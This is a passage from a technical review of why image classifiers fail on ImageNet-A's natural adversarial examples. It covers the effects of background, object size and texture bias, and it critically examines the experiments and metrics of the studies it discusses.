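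Many networks can also misclassify an image that contains nothing from another class. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) reports that most of the six classifiers it tested struggled with the same factors, including object size and viewpoint. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), every model misclassified the same 823 skin images, while chance would have produced at most about three. That estimate assumes that all images are equally likely to cause an error, so the result shows only that some images are harder than others. The paper's full title attributes this to ambiguity in the images.

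If ambiguity were the whole story, people ought to have trouble with the same images. Researchers measure this with error consistency. Suppose that two observers have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share $c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$ of the images. If the actual share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

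Two observers who are each right on 80% of the images would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance. If they match in this way on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and if they get exactly the same images wrong, it is 1.

*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in web-scale training sets, gives values of only 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other. They conclude that the features people use overlap more with each other than with the features models use. Their images were artificially distorted, though. On mildly distorted ones, several models came close to the human level on another measure, how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong class.

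The second measure, whether classifiers give the same wrong label, is more useful for natural adversarial examples. If the classifiers share a shortcut based on snow, they should all label the bus "snowplow". If the bus is blurred or badly framed, their wrong labels should vary. Accuracy on ImageNet-A can't separate these cases because all wrong labels count the same.

The best data of this kind come from text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of questions, compared with 13% expected at random, and 60% of the time on another. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, as did more accurate models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looked at cases in which two language models accept the same false claim, and attributed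 only about half of them to correlation between the models. It also found little difference between pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. Shared errors therefore don't seem to require a shared developer, but models from different developers may still have learned from much of the same text.

The evidence from photographs is only suggestive. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) ranks ImageNet validation images by how consistently different networks represent them internally. The least consistent images were often ambiguous, cluttered or atypical even to people, and the networks also agreed less about their labels. Ambiguity may therefore lead networks to choose different labels. If so, a shared shortcut is the better explanation when many classifiers give the same odd label, but it doesn't explain well why they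 would all fail in different ways.

### Do the images "often blend features"?

Collins and colleagues write that natural adversarial examples "often blend features from disparate classes", which is a stronger claim than that shortcuts cause some errors. They use it to explain why their own generated images look worse when those images combine unrelated classes. The obvious support for "often" would be a count of such examples, but none of the three papers they cite contains one.

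Hendrycks and colleagues give examples, and their impressions carry some weight because they looked at a great many images, but they don't report how many showed each kind of failure. Geirhos and colleagues give a general theory and examples from other research, and mention ImageNet-A only in a list of interesting benchmarks. Arjovsky and colleagues give theory, a thought experiment about cows and camels, and the coloured digits. Their paper appeared in the same month as ImageNet-A and doesn't discuss natural adversarial examples. The claim is a reasonable synthesis of the three papers, but it is Collins and colleagues' own, and their heatmaps add three more examples.

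Guo's figures for ImageNet's validation set come closest to a count, and they support the version of the claim that involves second objects. Among the correctly labelled images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, about two thirds showed several labelled objects, compared with about a third of all correctly labelled images. This result doesn't carry over directly to ImageNet-A, because its reviewers tried to exclude pictures that showed more than one class. The features of other classes in those images should mostly be backgrounds, colours and shapes, not complete objects.

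A proper count of the ImageNet-A images that contain features of the wrongly predicted class would be fairly easy to make. People could look at a sample of the images, each paired with the class that a classifier predicted, and say whether anything in the picture suggests that class. Because people are good at finding resemblances once they have been told what to look for, the same people should also judge images paired with a wrong class chosen at random. If they found a resemblance in 60% of the real pairs and 50% of the random ones, there would be little support for the claim that features of another class lead to the wrong label.

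### Features that people see and features that only the model uses

The answer also depends on what counts as a feature of another class. One generated image in RBT4DNN shows a moth on a daisy. Both "moth" and "daisy" are available labels, so a person can immediately see why a classifier might choose either. The classifier labels another image a tick, but the paper notes that it clearly isn't one.

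In the first sense, a picture combines features of several classes if a person can also find something in it that belongs to the other class or usually appears with it. The moth on the daisy meets this definition, and so does the bus between snowbanks, even though there is no snowplow in the picture. People's judgements could then settle whether natural adversarial examples often blend features.

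In the second sense, a feature belongs to the other class if it raises the classifier's score for that class, whatever it looks like to a person. The claim is then true by definition of every natural adversarial example, because something in the image made the wrong class score highest. "Often" should therefore be "always", and readers learn nothing about the images from the claim.

Many cases fall in between. Few people would think of a cockroach when they see the snail's shadow, but most could probably understand the mistake once it was explained. The candle misclassified as a jack-o'-lantern has no pumpkin around it, but jack-o'-lanterns often contain candles.

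Other features cannot be explained in this way. Geirhos and colleagues describe an abstract pattern that networks confidently label a guitar, as well as fine-grained patterns that are predictive but almost invisible to people. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) studies shortcuts made up of small sets of frequencies, which are coarse or fine variations in brightness across the whole image. Because nobody could circle such a shortcut in a photograph, researchers have to measure how much each frequency matters to the classifier. Testing frequencies one at a time takes a lot of computation when there are many classes and the images are high-resolution.

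## Backgrounds, second objects and small targets

The effect of a background is easier to test than that of a hidden pattern of frequencies, because anyone can crop out most of the background and run the classifier again. Li and colleagues did this for almost all of ImageNet-A, and it corrected many errors. But cropping also makes the object larger, which may explain some of the corrections. A dragonfly that covers only a few pixels, for example, may be unrecognisable against any background.

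### Heatmaps that miss the object

Li and colleagues first compared the stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet-A with those in ImageNet. The ImageNet-A pictures had more clutter, and the animals, especially the foxes, filled less of the frame. Some of the stingrays were on a shore or in the air, whereas most of ImageNet's are in water. After looking at many other images, they concluded that the whole dataset was like this.

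They then ran ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, on 100 randomly chosen images, and it classified 6% correctly. For each image they used Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap of the regions that support a chosen class. In about 70% of the misclassified images, the heatmap for the wrong prediction didn't overlap with the object. For example, the network labelled one stingray a volcano with 88% confidence, and the heatmap highlighted the stingray's surroundings.

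When Li and colleagues generated the heatmap for the true class instead, it often fell on the animal. This fits the invented example of the school bus, in which the classifier detects the bus but the snow outweighs it. But the evidence is fairly weak, since they judged the overlap by eye. A heatmap that misses the object also doesn't show why it does. The background may resemble a volcano, or the network may have failed to detect a small stingray and had only the background to use.

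### A detector used as a classifier

If the background misleads a network, finding the object first should help. Li and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. It returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and they labelled the image with the class of the most confident box. In one photograph the detector found an ant (0.13), a breastplate (0.06) and a bison (0.06), so the label was "ant", which was correct.

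For training they used 110,664 ImageNet images from the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, all with a box around the labelled object. The detectors took larger images than ordinary classifiers do, so Li and colleagues also retrained several classifiers at the larger size. These are the percentages of ImageNet-A that each version got right:

| Network | Classifier, usual input | Classifier, larger input | Detector |
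|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 10.23 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 7.43 | 22.31 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17 | 15.32 | 22.17 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | | 45.74 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.70 | | 53.95 |

The larger input explains only a small part of the gain. The extra attention module in SE-ResNeXt-101 doubled the classifier's score but did not improve the detector's. Li and colleagues suggest that the module and the detector both reduce the influence of the background, so using both is no better than using one.

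The ResNeXt-101 detector proposed regions, and EfficientNet classified the 20 most promising ones as separate images, because training EfficientNet itself as a detector would have taken too much compute. The most confident prediction was used as the final answer. With AdvProp, a training method that adds deliberately perturbed images, this approach reached 53.95%, the best result Li and colleagues knew of for a model trained only on ImageNet.

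The EfficientNet results are more convincing. EfficientNet gained 8 to 9 points without being changed, while the other detectors had extra training and had learned from boxes that the classifiers never saw.

### Cropping by hand

Ten volunteers then drew a box around the object in each image, and Li and colleagues discarded everything outside it. They didn't retrain the networks. The last column here is the net fall in the number of errors:

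| Network | Whole image (%) | Cropped (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 | 25% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81 | 29.42 | 26% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 | 31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17 | 38.03 | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 | 27% |

ResNet-50 scores zero on the uncropped images because of the filter, so changing them can only help it. The ResNeXt networks have the same advantage to a lesser degree, since they share many of ResNet-50's errors. EfficientNet with AdvProp is a fairer test because it already got nearly half of the images right. Cropping could easily have lowered its score, but raised it by 15 points. Cropping therefore does help, but more than two thirds of each network's errors remain.

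How much of the benefit comes from losing the background, and how much from enlarging the object? Suppose that an object measures 107 by 73 pixels once the whole image has been shrunk to 224 by 224. ResNet-50 can also process inputs of 112 by 112, so Li and colleagues gave it the crop at that size, which removes the background but leaves the object about as large as before. They sorted the crops into five groups by size, and then repeated the test with every input twice as wide and twice as high:

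| Longer side of the object, in pixels | Images | Correct at about the original size (%) | Correct when doubled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 to 224 | 2,140 | 11.92 | 13.83 |
| 57 to 112 | 2,213 | 23.77 | 30.95 |
| 29 to 56 | 2,034 | 19.71 | 37.61 |
| 15 to 28 | 868 | 7.60 | 27.53 |
| 14 or less | 118 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
| All | 7,373 | 16.94 | 27.03 |

Li and colleagues attribute the rise from 0 to 16.94% mainly to the missing background, and the further rise to 25.17% mainly to enlargement. On this reading, the missing background accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

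The split is approximate. An object 60 pixels long also goes into the 112-pixel group, where it becomes nearly twice as long, so the first step includes some enlargement. The first step also includes whatever ResNet-50 would have gained from any change to the images. But ResNet-50 was trained on 224-pixel images and probably does badly on tiny ones, which would make the 16.94% too low.

Both columns leave out the background, so the difference between them is due to size. Doubling the size adds less than two points for the largest objects, but it raises accuracy on objects of 15 to 28 pixels from 7.60% to 27.53%. Many of those were too small for the network to recognise. However, only 986 of the images, about 13%, have an object of 28 pixels or less, so very small targets can't explain most of ImageNet-A.

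### Faulty labels and second objects

While drawing the boxes, the volunteers removed 127 images that showed objects of several classes or in which they couldn't recognise the target even though they knew the label. One image showed a pug with a Rottweiler and another showed a pug with a basketball, both of which are also ImageNet-A classes. An image labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, a plate of food labelled "pretzel" had no pretzel, and some supposed cucumber slices were eyeshades.

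The 127 images are 1.7% of the dataset, far below Guo's estimate that 10% of the labels are wrong. Unlike Guo's annotator, the volunteers knew the official labels and probably accepted some wrong ones, so 1.7% is probably an underestimate. If Guo is right, a perfect classifier would score only about 90% on ImageNet-A.

A picture in ImageNet-A may contain any number of things from outside its 200 classes, so most second objects are not labelling faults. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used an automatic detector for 1,203 kinds of object and found more objects per image in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, even when they compared only the classes that both datasets share.

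Taesiri and colleagues also give an example of a second object misleading a network. A ResNet-50 misclassified a picture of a pug, and its heatmap highlighted a kitchen appliance. They then adjusted the network slightly to make it give one confident answer across 16 random close-ups of the same picture. After that, the heatmap highlighted the dog, and the network labelled the picture correctly. This is only one picture, though, and the same procedure raised the network's score on the whole dataset from 0 to just 1.31%.

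### ImageNet-A-Plus

Li and colleagues used their boxes to build a version of ImageNet-A without the distracting backgrounds. They dropped images in which the object's share of the picture was less than an eighth of the average for its class in ImageNet, as well as images that ResNet-50 classified correctly once cropped. They then trimmed the remaining images until the object took up its usual share, which is 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox. The result, ImageNet-A-Plus, has 3,286 images.

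Trimming improved accuracy for every network except ResNet-50, which scores zero by construction. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp rose from 35.48% on the untrimmed images to 49.57% on the same images after trimming, and ResNeXt-101 rose from 5.23% to 13.39%.

To compare the networks with people, Li and colleagues trained four adults on the 200 classes. Two of them failed to reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet images and dropped out, which suggests that 200 classes are hard to remember. The other two labelled 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. Both were right on 384 images, one was right on 169, and both were wrong on 47. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only about 29, so some of the images are probably hard for anyone. The networks also did worse on the images that people found harder.

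People still do far better than the best network in the comparison, and unusually large backgrounds can't explain why. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the images had been filtered twice using ResNet-50 but never in the same way using people.

### Zooming without knowing where the object is

Taesiri and colleagues got a similar effect without using the object's location, which the volunteers knew. They enlarged each image and kept the centre, which raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. (Their main table gives the starting score as 0.21%.) This works because the objects in ImageNet-A are usually near the middle. At each of nine positions, they looked for a zoom level that gave the right answer. ResNet-50 did about 25 points better at the centre than at the worst position, compared with a gap of 1 to 5 points on most of the other datasets they tested.

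Since ResNet-50 starts near zero, the rise needs to be compared with the effect of other changes of view. In another experiment, they gave a network many views of each image and took the answer with the highest confidence. ResNet-50 scored 3.04% with nine shifted views at ordinary size, 2.79% with zoomed-out views and 16.11% with zoomed-in views. A change of view alone therefore seems to add about 3 points, and zooming in adds the rest.

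Most models that played no part in the filter improved as well:

| Model | One standard view (%) | Zoomed-in views (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.75 | 4.65 |
| VGG-16 | 2.69 | 11.55 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.37 | 11.68 |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.64 | 24.69 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 16.62 | 29.65 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28 | 76.57 |

On ordinary ImageNet images, the same zooming method lowered the score of every model Taesiri and colleagues tested it on. ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, lost 1.4 points on those images but gained 15 on ImageNet-A. Zooming in evidently corrects a problem particular to ImageNet-A's images.

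CLIP, the last model in the table, is a network trained on web images and their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, such as "a photo of a lynx", so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. Its gain from zooming is less clear than the other models'. Averaging the zoomed-in views instead of taking the most confident one lowered its score to 68.16%, and ten ordinary crops did better than zooming, at 78.25%. Enlarging the image and cropping to the centre made CLIP worse, and so did shrinking the image. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP already does something like zooming internally, or that it needs some of the background that a close crop removes. In either case, small objects in the middle of the picture don't seem to be its main difficulty.

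Taesiri and colleagues also measured the best possible crop. They made 324 views of each image and counted it as solved if any one of them led to the right label. By this measure ResNet-50 solves 66.68% of ImageNet-A, ViT-B/32 78.03% and CLIP 98.45%, which sounds as if nearly everything were a matter of framing. But a person who guessed at random among 200 classes 324 times would be right at least once for

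$$1 - \left(\tfrac{199}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 80\%$$

of the images. A network's guesses on overlapping views are not independent, so this is not quite a fair baseline, but it shows how generous the measure is.

With 36 views, random guessing solves about 17% of images, while ResNet-50 solves 55.68%, ConvNeXt-Base (a stronger network from 2022) 82.25% and CLIP 97.16%. These numbers are more informative, but they are also too high, because Taesiri and colleagues chose the 36 views that together solved the most of these same images, and because in practice nobody can pick the best view for an image without knowing the answer.

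### Small objects on the wrong background

Cropping and zooming change the background and the object's size together. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied them separately. They cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with an image-repair network, and pasted each object back at one of three sizes. It went either onto its own repaired background or onto one from another class. These are the percentages correct for objects in the centre of a 224-pixel image:

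| Side of the object, in pixels | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, other background | CLIP-trained ViT, own background | CLIP-trained ViT, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 65.87 | 46.58 | 71.31 | 46.43 |
| 84 | 56.46 | 28.44 | 63.65 | 28.56 |
| 56 | 38.62 | 8.71 | 44.78 | 7.15 |

Halving the side of the object lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, and changing the background of the larger object lowers it by 19. Doing both lowers it by 57 points, more than the sum of the two losses. This may be because a small object provides little evidence, so the prediction depends more on the background. In one example, a different network labelled a goldfish correctly at 112 pixels but labelled it a sea lion at 84.

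The 56-pixel objects are large enough to recognise. After Fatima and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of every combination of size, position and background, its accuracy on small objects on other backgrounds rose from around 10% to 54.56%. Ordinary training had not taught the network to use the information available at that size. However, the pasted objects were rectangles, so the retrained network may partly have learned to look for a rectangle with a visible edge, which would be useless on real photographs.

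The second network was trained first as a CLIP model and then on ImageNet. It did no better on unfamiliar backgrounds, but the ImageNet training may have undone some of CLIP's advantage. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that CLIP becomes markedly less robust even when only a new last layer is trained on ImageNet.

*Spuriosity Rankings* also bears on why errors transfer between models. It measures how much the accuracy of 89 models on each class depends on the class's usual cues, such as a typical background. The results were strongly correlated across models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.69. Models therefore tend to depend on such cues for the same classes, as would be expected if they had learned the same shortcuts.

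### Background reliance in CLIP and multimodal models

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that CLIP's high scores on datasets like ImageNet-A are misleading, because those datasets target the shortcuts that ImageNet models use. They built a dataset called CounterAnimal to target the shortcuts that CLIP uses. They downloaded animal photographs from iNaturalist and removed unclear ones, including those in which the animal didn't fill most of the frame. Then they labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran a small CLIP model on the photographs.

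The dataset contains the 45 classes for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate form the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate form the "hard" group. The model recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass. Over the whole dataset, its accuracy fell from 67.13% on the easy photographs to 36.95% on the hard ones.

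That 30-point drop is partly a product of the selection, like ResNet-50's zero on ImageNet-A. Other models make a better comparison:

| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

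Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. This holds among models with similar scores on the easy photographs, though the difference is small for the CLIP model trained on the more carefully filtered DataComp collection. But the photographs were selected using a CLIP model, and models tend to look worse on tests filtered with a model of the same kind. *From What to How* (2025), which uses a different method, finds instead that CLIP was less affected by misleading cues than linear classifiers were. It was much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture.

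Wang and colleagues also tested two early multimodal chatbots, which pair a CLIP-type image network with a language model. With 20 possible answers per picture, MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 47.99% to 39.73% and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.06% to 30.09%. These are relative drops of 17% and 25%, so the language model doesn't appear to have removed the problem.

A more basic doubt is whether CounterAnimal measures the effect of backgrounds at all. Flamingos against the sky are usually flying and those in water are usually standing, so the two groups also differ in pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that misleading backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gaps. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to measure how much backgrounds contribute. They hid one region of an image at a time from CLIP and recorded how much the match with the predicted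 class weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most were in the background.

The background caused only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet and 6.7% of its errors on CounterAnimal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of its hard ones, and the background caused 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, a difference that explains about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most of its errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

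This probably understates the effect of the background. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass a brown bear. The region that best supports "brown bear" is the bear itself, so Agarwal and colleagues' method would count the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though the grass may have led CLIP to choose the wrong one. Their method finds errors in which the label comes from the background instead of the object, like the stingray labelled a volcano, but it can miss errors in which the background only affects the choice between similar classes.

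Replacing the background would reveal both kinds. Agarwal and colleagues also did this, using an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different settings. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost almost 24 points on average, though the loss ranged from hardly anything for some classes to more than 50 for others. Part of the loss may come from flaws in the edited images.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) tries to make CLIP more reliable on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. It uses a language model to find components of CLIP's last four layers that mostly represent backgrounds or locations, and then switches them off. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal for a stricter test than the original. It trains a classifier on, for example, ptarmigans only in snow and prairie chickens only on grass, and then tests it with the backgrounds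 swapped. A classifier that has learned only the background will get nearly all of the swapped pictures wrong.

Shrinking the object in Agarwal and colleagues' edited images lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 25.0%, while the background-driven share of its errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Background-driven errors went from about 7% to 25% of all images, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the lost accuracy. Changing the viewpoint instead lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but background-driven errors account for only about a fifth of that loss. Larger models had the same weakness. The most accurate of the 18 models tested fell from 65.2% to 39.3% when the objects shrank, and the background-driven share of its errors nearly doubled.

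## Texture and colour typical of another class

Cropping out the background removed less than a third of each network's errors on ImageNet-A, so many of the images are probably hard for another reason. One possible reason is that the object has a texture or colour typical of another class. Researchers suspected texture before ImageNet-A existed because of an experiment that used an image of a cat with the texture of elephant skin.

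### The cue-conflict experiment

Two years before the paper on shortcuts, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the family that includes ResNet-50. Their early layers look only at small patches of the image.)

The 1,280 "cue-conflict" images were made by combining pictures of objects with pictures of textures. The sources were 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. All four networks in the study classified these pictures correctly. Each pair was combined by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's features match those of the object picture and the correlations between features match those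 of the texture picture. The correlations are sums over the whole image and contain no information about position, so in principle they capture a texture without the outline of the object.

People and networks then assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. If $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture, the shape bias is

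$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and four networks on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant, with 63.9% confidence.

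Ordinary training does little to make a network learn an object's whole shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a modified ResNet-50 that was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels and couldn't relate distant patches to one another. The true class was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 92.9% for the unmodified network.

These results suggest an explanation for natural adversarial examples, which is that a texture in a photograph could outweigh the shape of a dragonfly, just as elephant skin can outweigh the shape of a cat. But the formula leaves out answers that match neither class, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that both people and networks found a substantial fraction of the images hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let CNNs choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.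 The networks named the shape class for 4% of the images, the texture class for 21%, and neither for the other three quarters.

### Texture bias in newer networks

Newer networks have a higher shape bias on the same test. In *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021), ResNet-50 scored 26% and a large vision transformer 55%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) gives about 60% for a large CLIP model, and 53% to 74% for models that answer written questions about pictures. All of these scores are well below those of people.

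It is less clear how much of this is due to texture, because the texture in a cue-conflict image covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that confining the texture to the object raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as special training against texture would have. Part of the original result may therefore reflect how much of the picture the texture filled.

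Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, took a different approach. Instead of setting two cues against each other, they weakened one at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They cut images into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape too, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. These are the percentages of the original accuracy that remained:

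| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

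Shuffling small pieces of an image preserves the texture within each piece, but the basic ResNet-50 still lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, so texture alone is evidently not enough for it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and that modern training reduces this dependence.

The comparison with texture is less even than it appears in the table. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about half of the texture in the images, while shuffling the small pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing more of the texture might have lowered the networks' accuracy further. The researchers also used mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, which are very unlike those in ImageNet-A.

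Kim and colleagues also tested the cues separately, using shape-only pictures of ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as the hourglass, and texture-only pictures of ten classes with distinctive textures, such as brain coral. Each picture's score is one divided by the position of the correct class in the network's ranking, so second place scores 1/2. Texture made up about half (0.49) of ResNet-50's combined score, whereas the cue-conflict images had given 0.77. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of networks trained on very large image collections, leaned towards shape.

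*Position*, a 2026 conference paper, still supports the idea of texture bias. It compares the conflict and suppression methods on the same simple images and finds that standard CNNs consistently choose texture over overall shape when the two compete. It attributes this mainly to the networks' architecture. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier result in which Geirhos and colleagues raised the shape bias of the same ResNet-50 architecture from 22% to 81% by changing only the training images. Burgert and colleagues also found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and ones trained on medical images more on colour, so the data must matter a good deal.

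The papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Weakening a cue tests whether a network needs it when all the cues point to the same class, while a cue-conflict image tests which cue determines the prediction when they point to different classes. A photograph of an object with a misleading texture also contains conflicting cues, so a network that classifies ordinary photographs well without texture could still misclassify it.

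### The Texture Association Value

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) tried to show in *Err on the Side of Texture* that this happens in real photographs. They noticed that ImageNet-A images ResNet-50 had labelled "honeycomb" had very similar textures but showed unrelated objects. To look for such cases systematically, they first had to find out which textures a network associates with which classes.

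They used 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "grid", "striped" and "fluffy". A network trained on ImageNet-1K classified all of them, and they counted the pictures $N_{ij}$ of texture $i$ that the network assigned to class $j$. The Texture Association Value (TAV) is a product of four factors:

$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1 - TH_i)\,PO_{ij}\,(1 - OH_j)$$

- $PT_{ij}$ is the share of texture $i$'s pictures that the network assigned to class $j$.
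- $TH_i = -\sum_j PT_{ij} \log PT_{ij}$ is the entropy of texture $i$, which is zero if all its pictures went to one class and grows as they spread over more.
- $PO_{ij}$ is the share of the pictures assigned to class $j$ that had texture $i$.
- $OH_j = -\sum_i PO_{ij} \log PO_{ij}$ is the entropy of class $j$, which is zero if it attracted only one texture.

A high value therefore requires a texture that goes mostly to one class and a class that attracts mostly that texture. Here is an invented example with two textures, 100 pictures of each, and three classes:

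| Texture | Window screen | Zebra | Shower curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Striped | 0 | 80 | 20 |

For "grid" and "window screen", $PT$ is 0.9, and $PO$ is 1 because no striped picture went to that class. The entropy of "grid" is 0.325 with natural logarithms, and that of "window screen" is 0. The TAV is $0.9 \times 0.675 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.607$. For "grid" and "shower curtain", $PT$ is 0.1 and $PO$ is 0.333. The entropy of "shower curtain" is 0.637 because pictures of both textures went to that class. The TAV is $0.1 \times 0.675 \times 0.333 \times 0.363 \approx 0.008$. The TAV of "striped" is 0.400 with "zebra" and 0.024 with "shower curtain".

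The formula has a problem that doesn't show up with only two textures and three classes. Hoak and colleagues write it with plain entropies and don't mention normalising them. Entropy can reach 6.9 over 1,000 classes and 4.0 over 56 textures, so one minus the entropy can be far below zero. Suppose that a texture's pictures are split equally among ten classes, and that one of those classes receives pictures equally from ten textures. Both entropies are 2.30, so both factors are −1.30 and their product is +1.70. The TAV is then 0.017, twice the value for "grid" and "shower curtain", although this texture and this class have no particular connection. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would keep both factors between 0 and 1. If the code behind the paper does that, the problem disappears.

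### From texture pictures to photographs

The next step is to assign one of the 56 textures to a photograph. Each texture has a row of TAVs, one per class. Hoak and colleagues compare that row with the network's confidences for the photograph, $p(x)$, and choose the texture with the greatest similarity:

$$\text{TID}(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x) \cdot \text{TAV}_i}{\|p(x)\|\,\|\text{TAV}_i\|}$$

TID stands for texture identification. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends on the relative sizes of the numbers in each list, not on their overall size. In the invented example, the network gives a photograph 5% for "window screen", 85% for "zebra" and 10% for "shower curtain". The similarity is 0.06 with "grid" and 0.997 with "striped", so the method assigns the texture "striped" to the photograph.

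Normalisation matters here as well, because the factor $1 - TH_i$ multiplies the whole row for texture $i$. A positive factor does not affect the choice. A negative one reverses the sign of every similarity for that texture, so the photographs that should match it best get the lowest scores.

To check the method, Hoak and colleagues gave ten graduate students 200 ImageNet validation images each. For every image, the students chose from four textures, one assigned by the method and three picked at random. Their choice matched the method's 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". Some disagreements were reasonable, as when students chose "swirly" for several coiled snakes and the method assigned "flecked", which fits the scales.

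So the method picks up something that people can see, even if the entropies are not normalised. But 61% is modest agreement when there are only four options. If the students recognised the method's texture in some images and guessed in the others, they recognised it in 48% of the images. The instructions also let them name more than one texture, which may have raised the agreement.

### Textures in ImageNet-A

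Hoak and colleagues defined the usual texture of a class as the one their method most often assigned to the validation images that the network put in that class. For every image in ImageNet-A, they then compared the assigned texture with the usual textures of its true and predicted classes.

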